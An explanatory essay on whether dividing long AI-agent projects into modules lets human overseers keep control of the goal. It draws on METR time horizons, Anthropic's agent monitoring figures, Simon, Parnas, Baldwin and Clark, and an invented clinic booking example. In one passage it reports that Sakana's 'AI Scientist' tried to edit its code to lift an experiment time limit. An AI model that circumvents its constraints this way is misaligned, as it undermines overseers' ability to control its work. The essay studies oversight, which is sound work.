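# Whether splitting long projects into modules keeps human overseers in control of the goal

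## What it means to control the goal of a project carried out by AI

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language, then plans and carries out the work by running code, editing files and using other software. Companies now give agents, singly or in teams, projects that no person could follow step by step. One common proposal for keeping people in charge is to divide each project into modules that different builders can make separately. People set the overall goal, approve the division and check each module on delivery. Engineers and managers have long run large human projects this way. Whether it also keeps people in control when the builders are AI systems depends on what happens to the many choices that nobody wrote down.

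### How long the projects are

The usual measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

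The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the times humans take to complete tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

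METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also counts only coherent tasks that nobody could trivially split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A time horizon is therefore arguably closer to the size of one module than to the size of a project, and a project of many modules can far exceed it.

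Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, and AI agents succeed at it less consistently. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks concerning how trained models run.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, is the best source on the scale of AI's work inside one company. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, worked with people on more than 90% of it and ran fully autonomously in none of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). On Anthropic's scale, AI leads a task when it does most of the work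 from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share Claude led in February was under 1%. Claude rated the tasks itself, so the exact percentage calls for some caution. Claude also writes about 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's filing for a stock-market listing.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that August. Software screened more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked roughly one in 47,000. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to a human reviewer. Nobody can supervise work on that scale by reading it all as it happens. People who want to direct it have to choose a few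 things to check, and dividing a project into modules is one way to choose them.

### A clinic and its booking system

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to build appointment booking software that "makes good use of doctors' time and treats patients well". The clinic's manager is the overseer, the person whose goal the project should serve and who may approve, correct or stop it. The AI splits the job into four parts: (1) a no-show predictor, which estimates how likely each patient is to miss an appointment; (2) a scheduler, which assigns patients to slots; (3) a reminder service, which messages patients; and (4) a management report, which gives the manager monthly figures.

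Each of these is a module, a part of a project that someone can build mostly without knowing how others build the rest. Whoever writes the reminder service need not know how the predictor makes its estimates. They do need to know the interface, which is everything one module may rely on about another, including inputs, outputs, formats, timing and promised behaviour. For instance, the interface between the predictor and the scheduler might be that the scheduler sends a patient's record and an appointment date and gets back a number between 0 and 1 within a second.

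A specification is the written statement of what a module must do, and the checker compares the finished module with it. The predictor's specification might require a certain accuracy on last year's appointments. The architecture is the choice of modules, what each is for and how they connect. It really is a choice. The AI system could have put prediction and scheduling into one module, or left out the management report. (Engineers call the decisions that bind all modules from the start "design rules".)

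No specification covers everything. A builder's discretion is the set of choices the builder can make without violating the specification. Most of these choices are harmless, such as how to name a variable or which of two equally good sorting methods to use. Others are value-laden, meaning that they trade one person's interest, or one aim, against another, so technical facts alone cannot settle them. A choice can be value-laden even if it was made well and no one who saw it would object.

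The clinic's scheduler needs a rule for when to double-book, which means giving two patients the same slot because one is expected to stay away. In the code, this rule is likely to be a single threshold on the predictor's output, and it looks like any other engineering setting. Double-booking saves the doctor's time if one patient stays away, but makes someone wait if both arrive. Attendance records don't determine how much waiting an hour of a doctor's time is worth, or who should do the waiting. The manager's goal mentions both doctors and patients but gives no rate of exchange between them, so if the specification omits one too, the builder of the scheduler has to choose it.

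Choices of this sort turn up wherever people describe work in technical shorthand. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh point to the phrase "removed outliers" in scientific papers. The phrase covers decisions about which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the final result could tolerate, though it sounds like routine cleanup.

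### Three abilities

For the clinic, controlling the goal of a project means being able to set the goal, notice departures from it that matter, and redirect the work without unreasonable expense or effort. One can test each of these abilities separately.

A person sets the goal of a project only if a different instruction would have led to a different product. Suppose a manager asks an AI system for a patient scheduler and adds that no patient should wait more than half an hour. If the system would have delivered the same scheduler without that line, the manager did not set the requirement by writing it down.

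One way to test whether an overseer notices departures from the goal that matter is to plant a fault. For example, someone changes the scheduler so that new patients always get the least convenient slots, doesn't tell the manager, and counts the weeks until the manager finds out. A departure matters if the overseer would object to it once they understood it. The overseer doesn't need to notice every departure, because a manager who investigated every small deviation would be back to following the work step by step.

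An overseer can measure how hard a project is to redirect by asking for a change and adding up the money and time it takes, the number of modules somebody has to rebuild, and what patients put up with in the meantime. This difficulty belongs in the definition of control because an overseer can redirect almost any project by scrapping it and starting again. How much difficulty is bearable also depends on the overseer. A rebuild that would barely affect a hospital chain could ruin a practice with two doctors.

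An overseer can have some of these abilities and lack others. Passi and Singh describe the "AI Scientist", an early attempt by the company Sakana AI to automate research. Its developers put a time limit on experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. The developers had failed to set a constraint, but they noticed because they were testing the system closely. The clinic's manager could easily be in the opposite position, with a carefully worded goal and full authority to halt the project, but a monthly report that covers only doctors' idle minutes. Passi and Singh remark that a pause button is little help to a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Or the manager may learn from complaints in the waiting room that double-booking has gone too far, and then discover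 that changing the rule means rebuilding three modules.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. They define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. They distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them, and list four requirements for control. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them later. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of its subsystems must agree well enough with the higher goals and, where the subsystems overlap, with one another.

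Much of this matches the three abilities. Noticing is a form of sensing, and redirecting is a form of intervention. A lack of requisite variety is one reason redirecting can take too much effort. The requirement about subsystems applies to modules. For example, a scheduler that optimizes only for full calendars can work against both the clinic's goal and the reminder service.

The two definitions differ in who does the sensing and intervening. Chin and colleagues place the loop in the system, which may consist of AI agents, and state that their framework does not require people to control AI systems. If the booking system reliably served doctors and patients, the clinic could count as in control on their definition, but not on the three-part definition, even though nobody there could have detected a failure. The broader definition has much in its favor, since patients care about how the clinic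 treats them and not about what its manager can inspect. But it depends on being able to tell whether the system has reached the goal, and Chin and colleagues allow that goals may be vague or never stated. "Treats patients well" is vague, and once a builder has filled in the details, the system can reliably succeed at the builder's version of the goal. The narrower definition is more useful for a project split into modules, because the open question there is who fills in those details.

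Two of their observations apply here unchanged. Control has levels, so the manager can lose all say over the choice of database and still control what the booking system is for. Control is also relative to a person or group, so the manager can have control without the patients having it, and the patients' interests count only so far as the manager's goal includes them.

### Two answers

On one view, human managers can control a long project only if it is split into modules. A manager who cannot read the code can still read a one-page architecture, ask why there are four modules and not three, approve the interfaces and insist on a test for each module. If a module turns out badly, someone can replace it without changing the rest. The manager then controls the project through a few visible decisions, much as a hospital director governs surgery without performing any. Modules also suit AI agents,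 which have improved fast on METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a good specification turns a piece of a large project into a task of that kind.

Evidence from current practice gives this view some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users typically did most of the planning, which means deciding what the agent should do, while Claude settled most questions of execution, or how to carry the work out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar split at a larger scale, in which agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Both companies sell the agents they describe, but the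 pattern is plausible.

The opposing view is that splitting a project into modules moves the decisive choices to places nobody checks. A module is convenient because outsiders can ignore its inside, but that is where the builder exercises discretion. Passi and Singh argue that people who give an agent a goal delegate the judgment about how to pursue it as well as the labour. The result can diverge from the goal when the agent turns the goal into a plan, and again when it carries out the plan. On this view, the distinction between "what" and "how" is falsely reassuring. The double-booking threshold is a value-laden choice about "how", and a researcher sorting the clinic's session logs would probably classify it as execution. A finding that people make the planning decisions therefore does not show that they make the value-laden ones.

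The AI's judgment may also be poor. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task with no automatic check, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this work, and METR places the newest ones "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier models were clearly below it. Better judgment would not answer the objection, though, because a builder who picks the threshold well has still picked it in the manager's place.

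Both sides can agree that modules hide detail. They disagree about what that detail contains and whether a check at the module's boundary would reveal it. A manager who reads the architecture, interfaces and specifications carefully keeps control of the goal if most of the value-laden choices appear in those documents. But if most of the choices are left to the builders, and the modules pass their tests whichever way the builders choose, the manager can approve every document without seeing the double-booking rule. The answer also depends partly on how the AI system divides the project into modules, since one division would put that rule in a document the manager signs and another would leave it as a number inside the scheduler.

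## How a project is cut into modules, and what each cut makes easy or hard to change

The AI system in the clinic example divided its booking software as most people would, into prediction, scheduling, reminders and reporting, which is roughly the order in which the software handles an appointment. Software engineers have known since the 1970s that dividing a program by its steps tends to make it harder to change later. Other ways of dividing it create their own problems for an overseer who wants to see what the builders decide.

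### Near-decomposability

Much of the theory of modules starts from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagines a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is nearly even throughout the building.

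Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable". Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. In a square table of the heat flow between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal and the rest are zero or small.

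An overseer can read one thermometer per room in far less time than one per cubicle. A second example in the same paper is relevant to corrections. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of about 1,000 parts and keep having to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An overseer who stops a project to correct it also interrupts the work, and does less damage if the finished pieces are stable on their own.

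Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but holds that they are common in nature and in organisations. One of his examples is the economy, where most industries trade heavily with only a few others, although consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. Later writers have been more doubtful. According to *Simon on complexity* (2013), the theory is significantly incomplete for social systems, given newer work on how large numbers of adapting individuals interact. Konrad Hinsen, who blogs about scientific computing, observes that the structure Simon described is not common in software and that today's development tools do not seem to support it.

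Somebody has to make a project nearly decomposable. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) makes a similar point about research, arguing that when a scientific problem splits neatly into parts, it is often because people have standardised their methods and divided their labour, not because the subject was already divided that way.

### Two ways to divide one program

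In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked where the boundaries between modules should go. His example is a program that makes an index from lines of text. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, producing every rotation of the line, and lists all the rotations in alphabetical order.

The first of Parnas's two divisions gives each step its own module: reading the text, rotating the lines, alphabetising them and printing them. A fifth module runs the other four in sequence. Based on small experiments, Parnas believed that most programmers would propose a similar division. The modules share the stored text and various tables, so whoever builds one has to know how the others lay out their data.

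In the second division, each module hides one design decision from the others. Only the line storage module contains code that depends on how the text is stored in memory. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of a line, and would work the same way if the storage changed. Parnas called this principle "information hiding". He then listed five decisions that somebody might well want to change and traced each change through both designs.

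| Change | Modules affected, division by steps | Modules affected, information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the text in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Pack the characters differently | Every module | Line storage |
| Store the rotated lines themselves, not an index to them | Rotation, alphabetising, output | Rotation |
| Alphabetise gradually, not all at once | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

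Parnas adds that the two designs could produce identical running programs. Their differences appear only when people try to understand or change the program. An overseer therefore can't tell from how well the product runs how hard the project will be to redirect.

He advises starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them. For the clinic, the list might include the prediction method, how reminders are sent, and the rule about which patients have to wait. That last rule could have its own module, which the AI system did not propose. The module would hold a small set of booking rules, including the double-booking threshold, that the scheduler would read. The manager could then change the rule without anyone rebuilding the scheduler.

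This advice has two weaknesses when applied to oversight. First, Parnas wanted to spare programmers from having to know about one another's work, but an overseer needs to know some of what the modules hide. Hiding the double-booking rule in a module makes it easy to change, but also makes it easy for the manager never to hear of it. Second, somebody has to predict the changes. *Where to draw the line?*, an essay on module boundaries, argues that this requires understanding what matters, and that such understanding emerges only with time and use. The clinic, for example, may learn that its waiting rule is contentious only once many patients are waiting.

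### Visible rules and hidden decisions

The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed these ideas into a general theory in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Their *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) gives three purposes for dividing a design into modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to leave room for an uncertain future. Their theory depends on a distinction between hidden and visible modules, which *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* summarizes. Decisions inside a hidden module do not affect other modules. Visible modules embody the design rules, which the builders of hidden modules must obey for the pieces to work together.

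At the clinic, the design rules might require every module to identify patients by the same number and to express the risk of a missed appointment as a probability. They could also forbid modules from using a patient's postcode. That rule would involve a value judgment, because postcodes may improve the predictions but put patients from poorer districts at a disadvantage.

An overseer faces a trade-off between noticing a choice and being able to change it. A design rule is visible from the beginning but hard to change later, because every module relies on it. A choice inside a hidden module is easy to change, but the overseer can easily miss it. If the manager makes the double-booking threshold a design rule, everybody will know about it, but several modules may come to depend on its exact value.

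Baldwin and Clark value modules mainly because they create options, letting many builders experiment separately and keep whatever works. This is also a reason for an overseer to be careful, because people can take up these options "without the permission of any central architect or planner", as they write in a passage Mark Nottingham quotes from their book. Their leading example is IBM, which divided its System/360 computers into modules in the 1960s. Other firms began selling devices that plugged into them. According to Baldwin, looking back on the book two decades later, IBM could not stop these firms from attaching their products and could only sue them afterwards. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. IBM's customers benefited, but IBM lost its say over much of what people built around the architecture it had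 designed.

### A matrix for the clinic

Engineers record which decisions depend on which in a design structure matrix, a square table with the same decisions down the side and across the top. An x means the decision in that row depends on the decision in that column. Here is a small one for the clinic, with two decisions per module.

| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
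| 1. Predictor: patient data used | ■ | x | | | | | | |
| 2. Predictor: prediction method | x | ■ | | | x | | | |
| 3. Scheduler: length of a slot | | | ■ | x | | | | |
| 4. Scheduler: double-booking threshold | | x | x | ■ | | | | |
| 5. Reminders: when to send them | | | | | ■ | x | | |
| 6. Reminders: language and channel | | | | | x | ■ | | |
| 7. Report: figures to include | | | | x | | | ■ | x |
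| 8. Report: how to group patients | | | | | | | x | ■ |

Eight of the eleven dependencies lie inside a module, in the blocks along the diagonal, and the other three cross a boundary between modules. First, the threshold depends on the prediction method, because a 30% risk may not mean the same thing under two different methods. Second, the figures worth reporting depend on the threshold, because waiting times become important if the threshold leads to heavy double-booking. Third, the prediction method depends on when the reminders go out, because a well-timed reminder changes who turns up.

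Fazelpour and colleagues measure how well a problem decomposes by the share of dependencies that fall inside a module, counting each decision as depending on itself. Their model has only two modules, but the same calculation works for four. At the clinic, 16 of the 19 dependencies, or 84%, fall inside a module.

Filling in such a matrix for a real project is slow. Baldwin explains that often only the people doing the work know about a dependency, and they may not be aware that they know it. Somebody has to interview them and then sort the rows and columns until any blocks appear. Most companies find this too expensive and wait for the dependencies to show up as errors and delays. Nobody can trace the dependencies of a process until it is running, so a matrix drawn up in advance is partly guesswork. A planner might easily overlook the link between reminders and predictions until the first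 month's attendance figures came in. On the podcast The Innovation Show, Baldwin argued that companies that want to use AI agents now have to map their own work this way, and that most never have.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the complete booking project involves sixty decisions. Any two of them might affect each other, which gives 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs to consider. Dividing the decisions into six modules of ten leaves 45 pairs in each module, or 270 in all. There are also 15 pairs of modules, each needing at most one interface, so the total to consider is at most 285, less than a sixth of the original number. The overseer has even less to consider if he or she leaves the 270 pairs to the builders and reads only the 15 interfaces and six specifications.

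The other 1,500 pairs, in which the two decisions belong to different modules, remain after the division. Each interface stands in for a hundred of them. If only 2% of those pairs matter and the interfaces leave them out, thirty important interactions go unexamined, twice the number of interfaces. Langlois (2023), an economist, writes that a modular system confines complexity to its parts. The division saves work to the extent that the complexity stays inside the modules.

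The Christensen Institute's *Definitions & Conditions for Modularity Theory* (2024) names three conditions for modularity, which *Where to draw the line?* explains. The people on both sides of an interface must know which properties of a component matter ("specifiability"), be able to measure them ("verifiability") and face no unpredictable dependencies across the interface ("predictability"). When all three hold, the Institute says, it doesn't matter who makes a component as long as it meets the specifications.

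The clinic's predictor meets some of these conditions. Its accuracy is easy to specify and to measure on last year's appointments, but its builder might not have predicted the dependency that the reminders create. "Treats patients well" is too vague to meet the first condition. The arithmetic is therefore most trustworthy for the parts of a project that least need the overseer's judgment.

### What a cut scatters

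Now suppose the manager wants no group of patients to wait much longer than another. This affects one decision in each of the four modules: which patient data the predictor uses, where the scheduler sets its threshold, which languages the reminders are in, and how the report groups patients. The languages matter because patients who can't read the reminders will miss more appointments, and the scheduler will then double-book them more often. The grouping matters because an overall average doesn't show differences between groups. Fairness is a cross-cutting requirement here, meaning that it depends on many modules and isn't the job of any single one. Privacy and safety often are too.

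A program has one main division into parts, and the code for any concern that does not match that division ends up scattered across the program. In 1999 Peri Tarr and colleagues called this problem the "tyranny of the dominant decomposition." In Parnas's earlier example, when the program was divided by steps, every module depended on how the program stored text, so changing the storage meant changing every module.

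The manager could ask for the four decisions that bear on fairness (numbers 1, 4, 6 and 8 in the matrix) to be put in one module and the rest in another. But then ten of the eleven dependencies would cross between modules, compared with three in the original design, and the builders would have to consult each other constantly. An engineer would have good technical grounds for preferring the original four modules.

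Those grounds depend on what went into the matrix. If equal waiting times are part of the goal, each of the four fairness decisions depends on the other three; how far the threshold can safely go, for example, depends on how many patients the reminders reach. That adds twelve dependencies, all of which cross boundaries in the original division. The original now has fifteen crossings and the new division has ten, so the engineer's criterion of few crossings favours the fairness module. The matrix is small and invented, but its details don't affect the main point, which is that the technically best division depends on which requirements the planner counts. Technical facts cannot settle whether equal waiting should count, so choosing a division involves a value judgment.

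Module boundaries also affect which conflicts an outsider can see. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, argues that if one module in an AI system handles both reasoning and knowledge, the system cannot detect a conflict between an inference and a fact. Chai reports no experiment, but the same reasoning applies to the clinic. If one module both predicts missed appointments and schedules patients, the predicted probabilities never pass through an interface, so nobody outside the module can check them. Chai compares drawing the boundaries to writing a constitution and concludes that people should draw them. The comparison is not enough to support this conclusion, because a person who doesn't know the dependencies may accidentally draw boundaries that hide the same conflicts.

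### Who makes the cut

In many AI projects, an AI agent called an orchestrator splits a task and hands the pieces to other agents, its sub-agents. Some software architects think leaving the division to an AI agent is a mistake. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led a 90-minute discussion with 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference in Germany in July 2026, which they report in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). The group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, write the rules that guide AI agents and answer for the result. One participant specifically included the division into components among the decisions people should make, because it shapes how the system can evolve. Another described a company's document of binding rules, or "design rules" in Baldwin and Clark's terms, that only humans may edit.

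The participants' stories suggest that practice is looser. One asked Claude whether a component should become a separate service, and Claude agreed and then carried out the split "after a few back and forth". Others discussed people who build software from a rough description and never think about architecture. One participant said of these cases, "Whoever did the harness, did the architecture". The harness is everything around the language model, including its standing instructions, the company's standards and the automatic checks. If the clinic's manager types one sentence into such a tool, the people who built the harness may decide much of the architecture without knowing about the clinic.

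These are opinions about who should decide, from people who chose to attend a conference on software design. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics and only one rated their architectural skill as expert. The discussion provides no evidence that projects stay closer to their overseers' goals when humans draw the module boundaries.

One participant worried that an architect who accepts a working solution from an AI never sees most of the alternatives, which helps explain why approving a plan gives less control than making one. The clinic's manager can look at the four sensible modules and confirm that the plan would work, but the plan wouldn't show that another division would have kept the fairness decisions together.

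The group also proposed a rule for allocating human attention. An architect can ignore the inside of a well-contained module whose properties can be measured from outside, and should concentrate on whatever is most critical, based on both how uncertain it is and how hard it is to change. The rule is sensible for choices such as which database to use, but a poor guide for value-laden ones. The double-booking threshold, for example, would probably rank low because anybody can change it in a minute, even though it affects how long people sit in a waiting room.

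### Changing the goal midway

A change that the planner foresaw usually stays inside one module. If the clinic switches its reminders from letters to text messages, only the reminder service should need work. If in the third month the manager requires equal waiting times across patient groups, all four modules need new specifications and new checks. They may also need a new design rule, such as that every module must record each patient's group. A one-sentence request from the overseer can therefore take far more work than a long list of changes to the reminders.

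Changing the design rules can mean changing the organisation too. *Making Design Rules*, a case study of radical innovation in tyre manufacturing, describes how the product and the manufacturing organisation had to adapt together as engineering knowledge changed and new rules replaced old ones.

People may also fail to recognise that a change crosses modules. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied "architectural innovation", a change in how components fit together that leaves the components themselves largely the same. Established firms were prone to miss it because their knowledge had become organised around the structure of their existing product. On The Innovation Show, Clark gave the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car from a company used to making big ones, which shook itself apart on the test track. Decades of unwritten knowledge about fitting parts into a large car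 no longer applied, and experience with the individual parts did not make up for it. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it treated equal waiting times as a matter for the scheduler alone. The scheduler's builder could meet the new requirement as written, while reminders in the wrong language kept causing the missed appointments that lead to double-booking.

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, retell a press account of a more expensive case, Intel's Itanium chip. Up to 500 people worked on it in separate groups, each on one piece, without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit together. When a manager first assembled the modules on a plan in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. After a new manufacturing process solved this problem, engineers made small changes to speed up slow signals and found that changing one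 module could disrupt the work of several hundred other people.

### Too few modules and too many

Ethiraj and Levinthal studied what happens when designers guess the number of modules wrong. They simulated a design problem with thirty yes-or-no decisions that fell into five modules of six decisions each, with strong dependencies inside each module and a few weak ones between them. Each decision contributed a random amount between 0 and 1 to performance, depending on its own setting and the settings of the decisions linked to it. The design's overall performance was the average of all thirty contributions.

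The simulated designers did not know about the five modules. Some treated the problem as one module, others as three, five, six, ten, fifteen or thirty. In each period, the designers picked one decision at random in each module and switched it if that improved the module's own score. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 100 times for 100 periods, from random starting points that scored about 0.5 on average.

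Designs with the correct five modules reached a score of 0.680. A single module improved more slowly because it tried only one change per period, but it had reached 0.663 by the end and 0.685 when the simulation ran for 1,000 periods. With thirty modules, the score fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and hardly improved after the tenth period. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, while those with ten or more did significantly worse.

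Designs with too many modules failed because each module was improved without regard for its effects on the rest. Improving one module undid gains in another, and adjusting that one undid gains in a third. The builder of each module could have truthfully reported progress throughout. Some disturbance of this kind is useful because it can move a design out of a mediocre arrangement, but with thirty modules the good arrangements never lasted.

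The result mostly held when ten simulated firms could also copy whole modules from one another. Each excess module then lowered performance by 0.0075 points, and each missing module lowered it by 0.0059. Having too many modules was the safer error only when firms copied modules and made no improvements of their own, and Ethiraj and Levinthal found it hard to think of real cases like that. They repeated the main experiment with 48 and 60 decisions and got similar results.

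The simulation conflicts with choosing the module size that gives the overseer the least to consider. For sixty decisions in equal modules, that size is five decisions, which makes twelve modules with 120 pairs of decisions inside them and 66 pairs of modules, or 186 things to consider. This count ignores which decisions depend on each other, so it would be the same for a booking system or a bridge. If the decisions actually fall into four large groups, twelve modules would give the overseer less to consider but would split up the dependencies that most need attention. Unless the overseer has good evidence about where the dependencies lie, fewer and larger modules are safer, even though each one hides more.

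Fazelpour and colleagues reached a compatible result with the same family of models. In their simulation, AI tools could advise researchers on one group of decisions but not on the rest. Giving all researchers the same advice helped only when the two groups of decisions were fairly independent and researchers relied moderately on the AI. Otherwise, it led the community to settle too early on similar approaches.

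Neither simulation changes the goal partway through, so neither directly measures how hard it is to redirect a project. Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated designers also switch one decision at a time and never consult each other. AI agents can coordinate better, at least when someone has told them which other modules to ask about.

### Whether cheap rewriting changes the answer

All of this theory dates from a time when rewriting a module took people weeks or months. If AI agents can rebuild three modules overnight, a bad cut may no longer matter much. The architects in the focus group raised this possibility but did not settle it. Van Heesch and colleagues record an unverified story about a logistics company whose system, several million lines long, seemed impossible to modernise. A small team reportedly spent several weeks building a harness to capture what the system had to preserve, and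 ended up with a much smaller equivalent. They also cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that the AI coding tool Cursor sped up development in the short run but made the code more complex in the long run. If that pattern holds, agents are making the code harder for themselves to change later.

A better test would let agents build the same system under several different divisions, then change the goal and compare how much work each change takes. Even if rewriting turned out to take almost no effort under any division, checking would still take work. In the sixty-decision project, rebuilding one module reopens 45 pairs of decisions and five interfaces. Rebuilding three reopens 135 pairs and 12 of the 15 interfaces, all but the three among the untouched modules, and the manager would have to read those 12 again.

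Each rebuild also lets the builder decide again what the specification leaves open. Suppose the manager had found and approved the double-booking threshold, but nobody had written it into a specification. An agent rebuilding the scheduler to meet a new requirement could choose a different threshold without violating any specification. The more often modules are rebuilt, the more important it is to record the choices an overseer has approved.

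A late change to the code can't recover data that the system never recorded. If the original booking system didn't record which patients needed an interpreter, the agents can add that field in minutes, but the clinic will still have no way to find out how long those patients waited last year.

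## What an interface specification settles and what it leaves to the builder

An agent that rebuilds the clinic's scheduler may change anything the specification leaves open. The obvious remedy is to write better specifications. Programmers have worked on this for decades, and one of their best-known methods borrows its terms from business contracts.

### Design by contract

*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) introduces the method with the example of a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package weighing no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. Each party's obligation is the other's benefit, and the courier owes nothing if the package exceeds the limits.

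Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, lets programmers write such terms into the code. A precondition is what the caller must guarantee before asking a module to do something, and it protects the module's builder, as Eiffel Software explains in its tutorial. A postcondition is what the module guarantees in return. An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every request, although the module may break it briefly while it works. The clinic's predictor might have this contract with the scheduler:

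| Term | Who must ensure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Scheduler | The patient has a record and the appointment is in the future |
| Postcondition | Predictor | The answer is a number between 0 and 1 and arrives within a second |
| Invariant | Predictor | The stored attendance history counts each appointment once |

The contract also lets an overseer find out which builder is at fault without reading either module's code, because a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the module.

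Meyer concludes that a module should not check its own preconditions, because duplicate checks add complexity and complexity causes bugs. Somebody still has to handle the cases that a precondition excludes. Suppose the predictor accepts only patients with an attendance history. Its builder doesn't have to handle new patients, so the scheduler's builder must decide whether to treat them as reliable or risky. Meyer considers such decisions a practical matter of dividing labour, and recommends whatever makes the architecture simplest. For new patients, the simplest rule might be to double-book all of them.

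A contract protects the client by stating how much the supplier must do, and it protects the supplier, Meyer writes, "by specifying how little is acceptable". Anything beyond that minimum is up to the supplier, who here is the builder.

### Discretion as a set

According to *Software Development by Refinement*, each specification "denotes a set of possible implementations". This allows an exact definition of a builder's discretion. For a specification S,

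D(S) = { m : m satisfies S },

where m ranges over all the modules that anyone could build. Adding a clause to S can remove modules from this set but never add any. With no clauses at all, the set contains every possible module. Meyer similarly notes that leaving out a postcondition has the same effect as writing the condition "true", which every outcome satisfies.

The size of D(S) is a poor measure of control, since renaming a variable produces a new member. Control depends on whether the members differ in ways the overseer cares about. Let G be the set of modules the overseer would accept after understanding them. If all of D(S) lies inside G, the specification settles everything that matters to the overseer. If only part of it does, the builder's choice determines whether the overseer would accept the module.

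Suppose the clinic's scheduler double-books every slot whose patient has a predicted risk of 0.3 or more. The manager tests predictors on last year's 1,000 appointments, of which patients missed 200 and kept 800. Under the contract, a predictor must give a risk of 0.3 or more to at least 120 of the missed appointments and at most 180 of the kept ones. The patients in those kept appointments would have arrived to find someone else booked into their slot. Patients who need an interpreter kept 200 of the 800 appointments.

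| Predictor relies mainly on | Missed appointments flagged | Kept appointments flagged | Share flagged, kept appointments with an interpreter | Share flagged, other kept appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past attendance | 120 | 180 | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 135 of 600 (22.5%) |
| Distance from the clinic | 120 | 180 | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Patient's language | 120 | 180 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

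The figures are invented, but the contract permits all three predictors. Under the third, among patients who turn up, those who need an interpreter are fifteen times as likely to have been double-booked as the others.

Meyer's rule for replacing one module with another, which he compares to subcontracting, is that the replacement may require less of its callers or guarantee them more, but not the reverse. Under this rule, any of the three predictors could replace any other, and the scheduler would still work. The rule doesn't cover interpreters, because the contract guarantees nothing about them.

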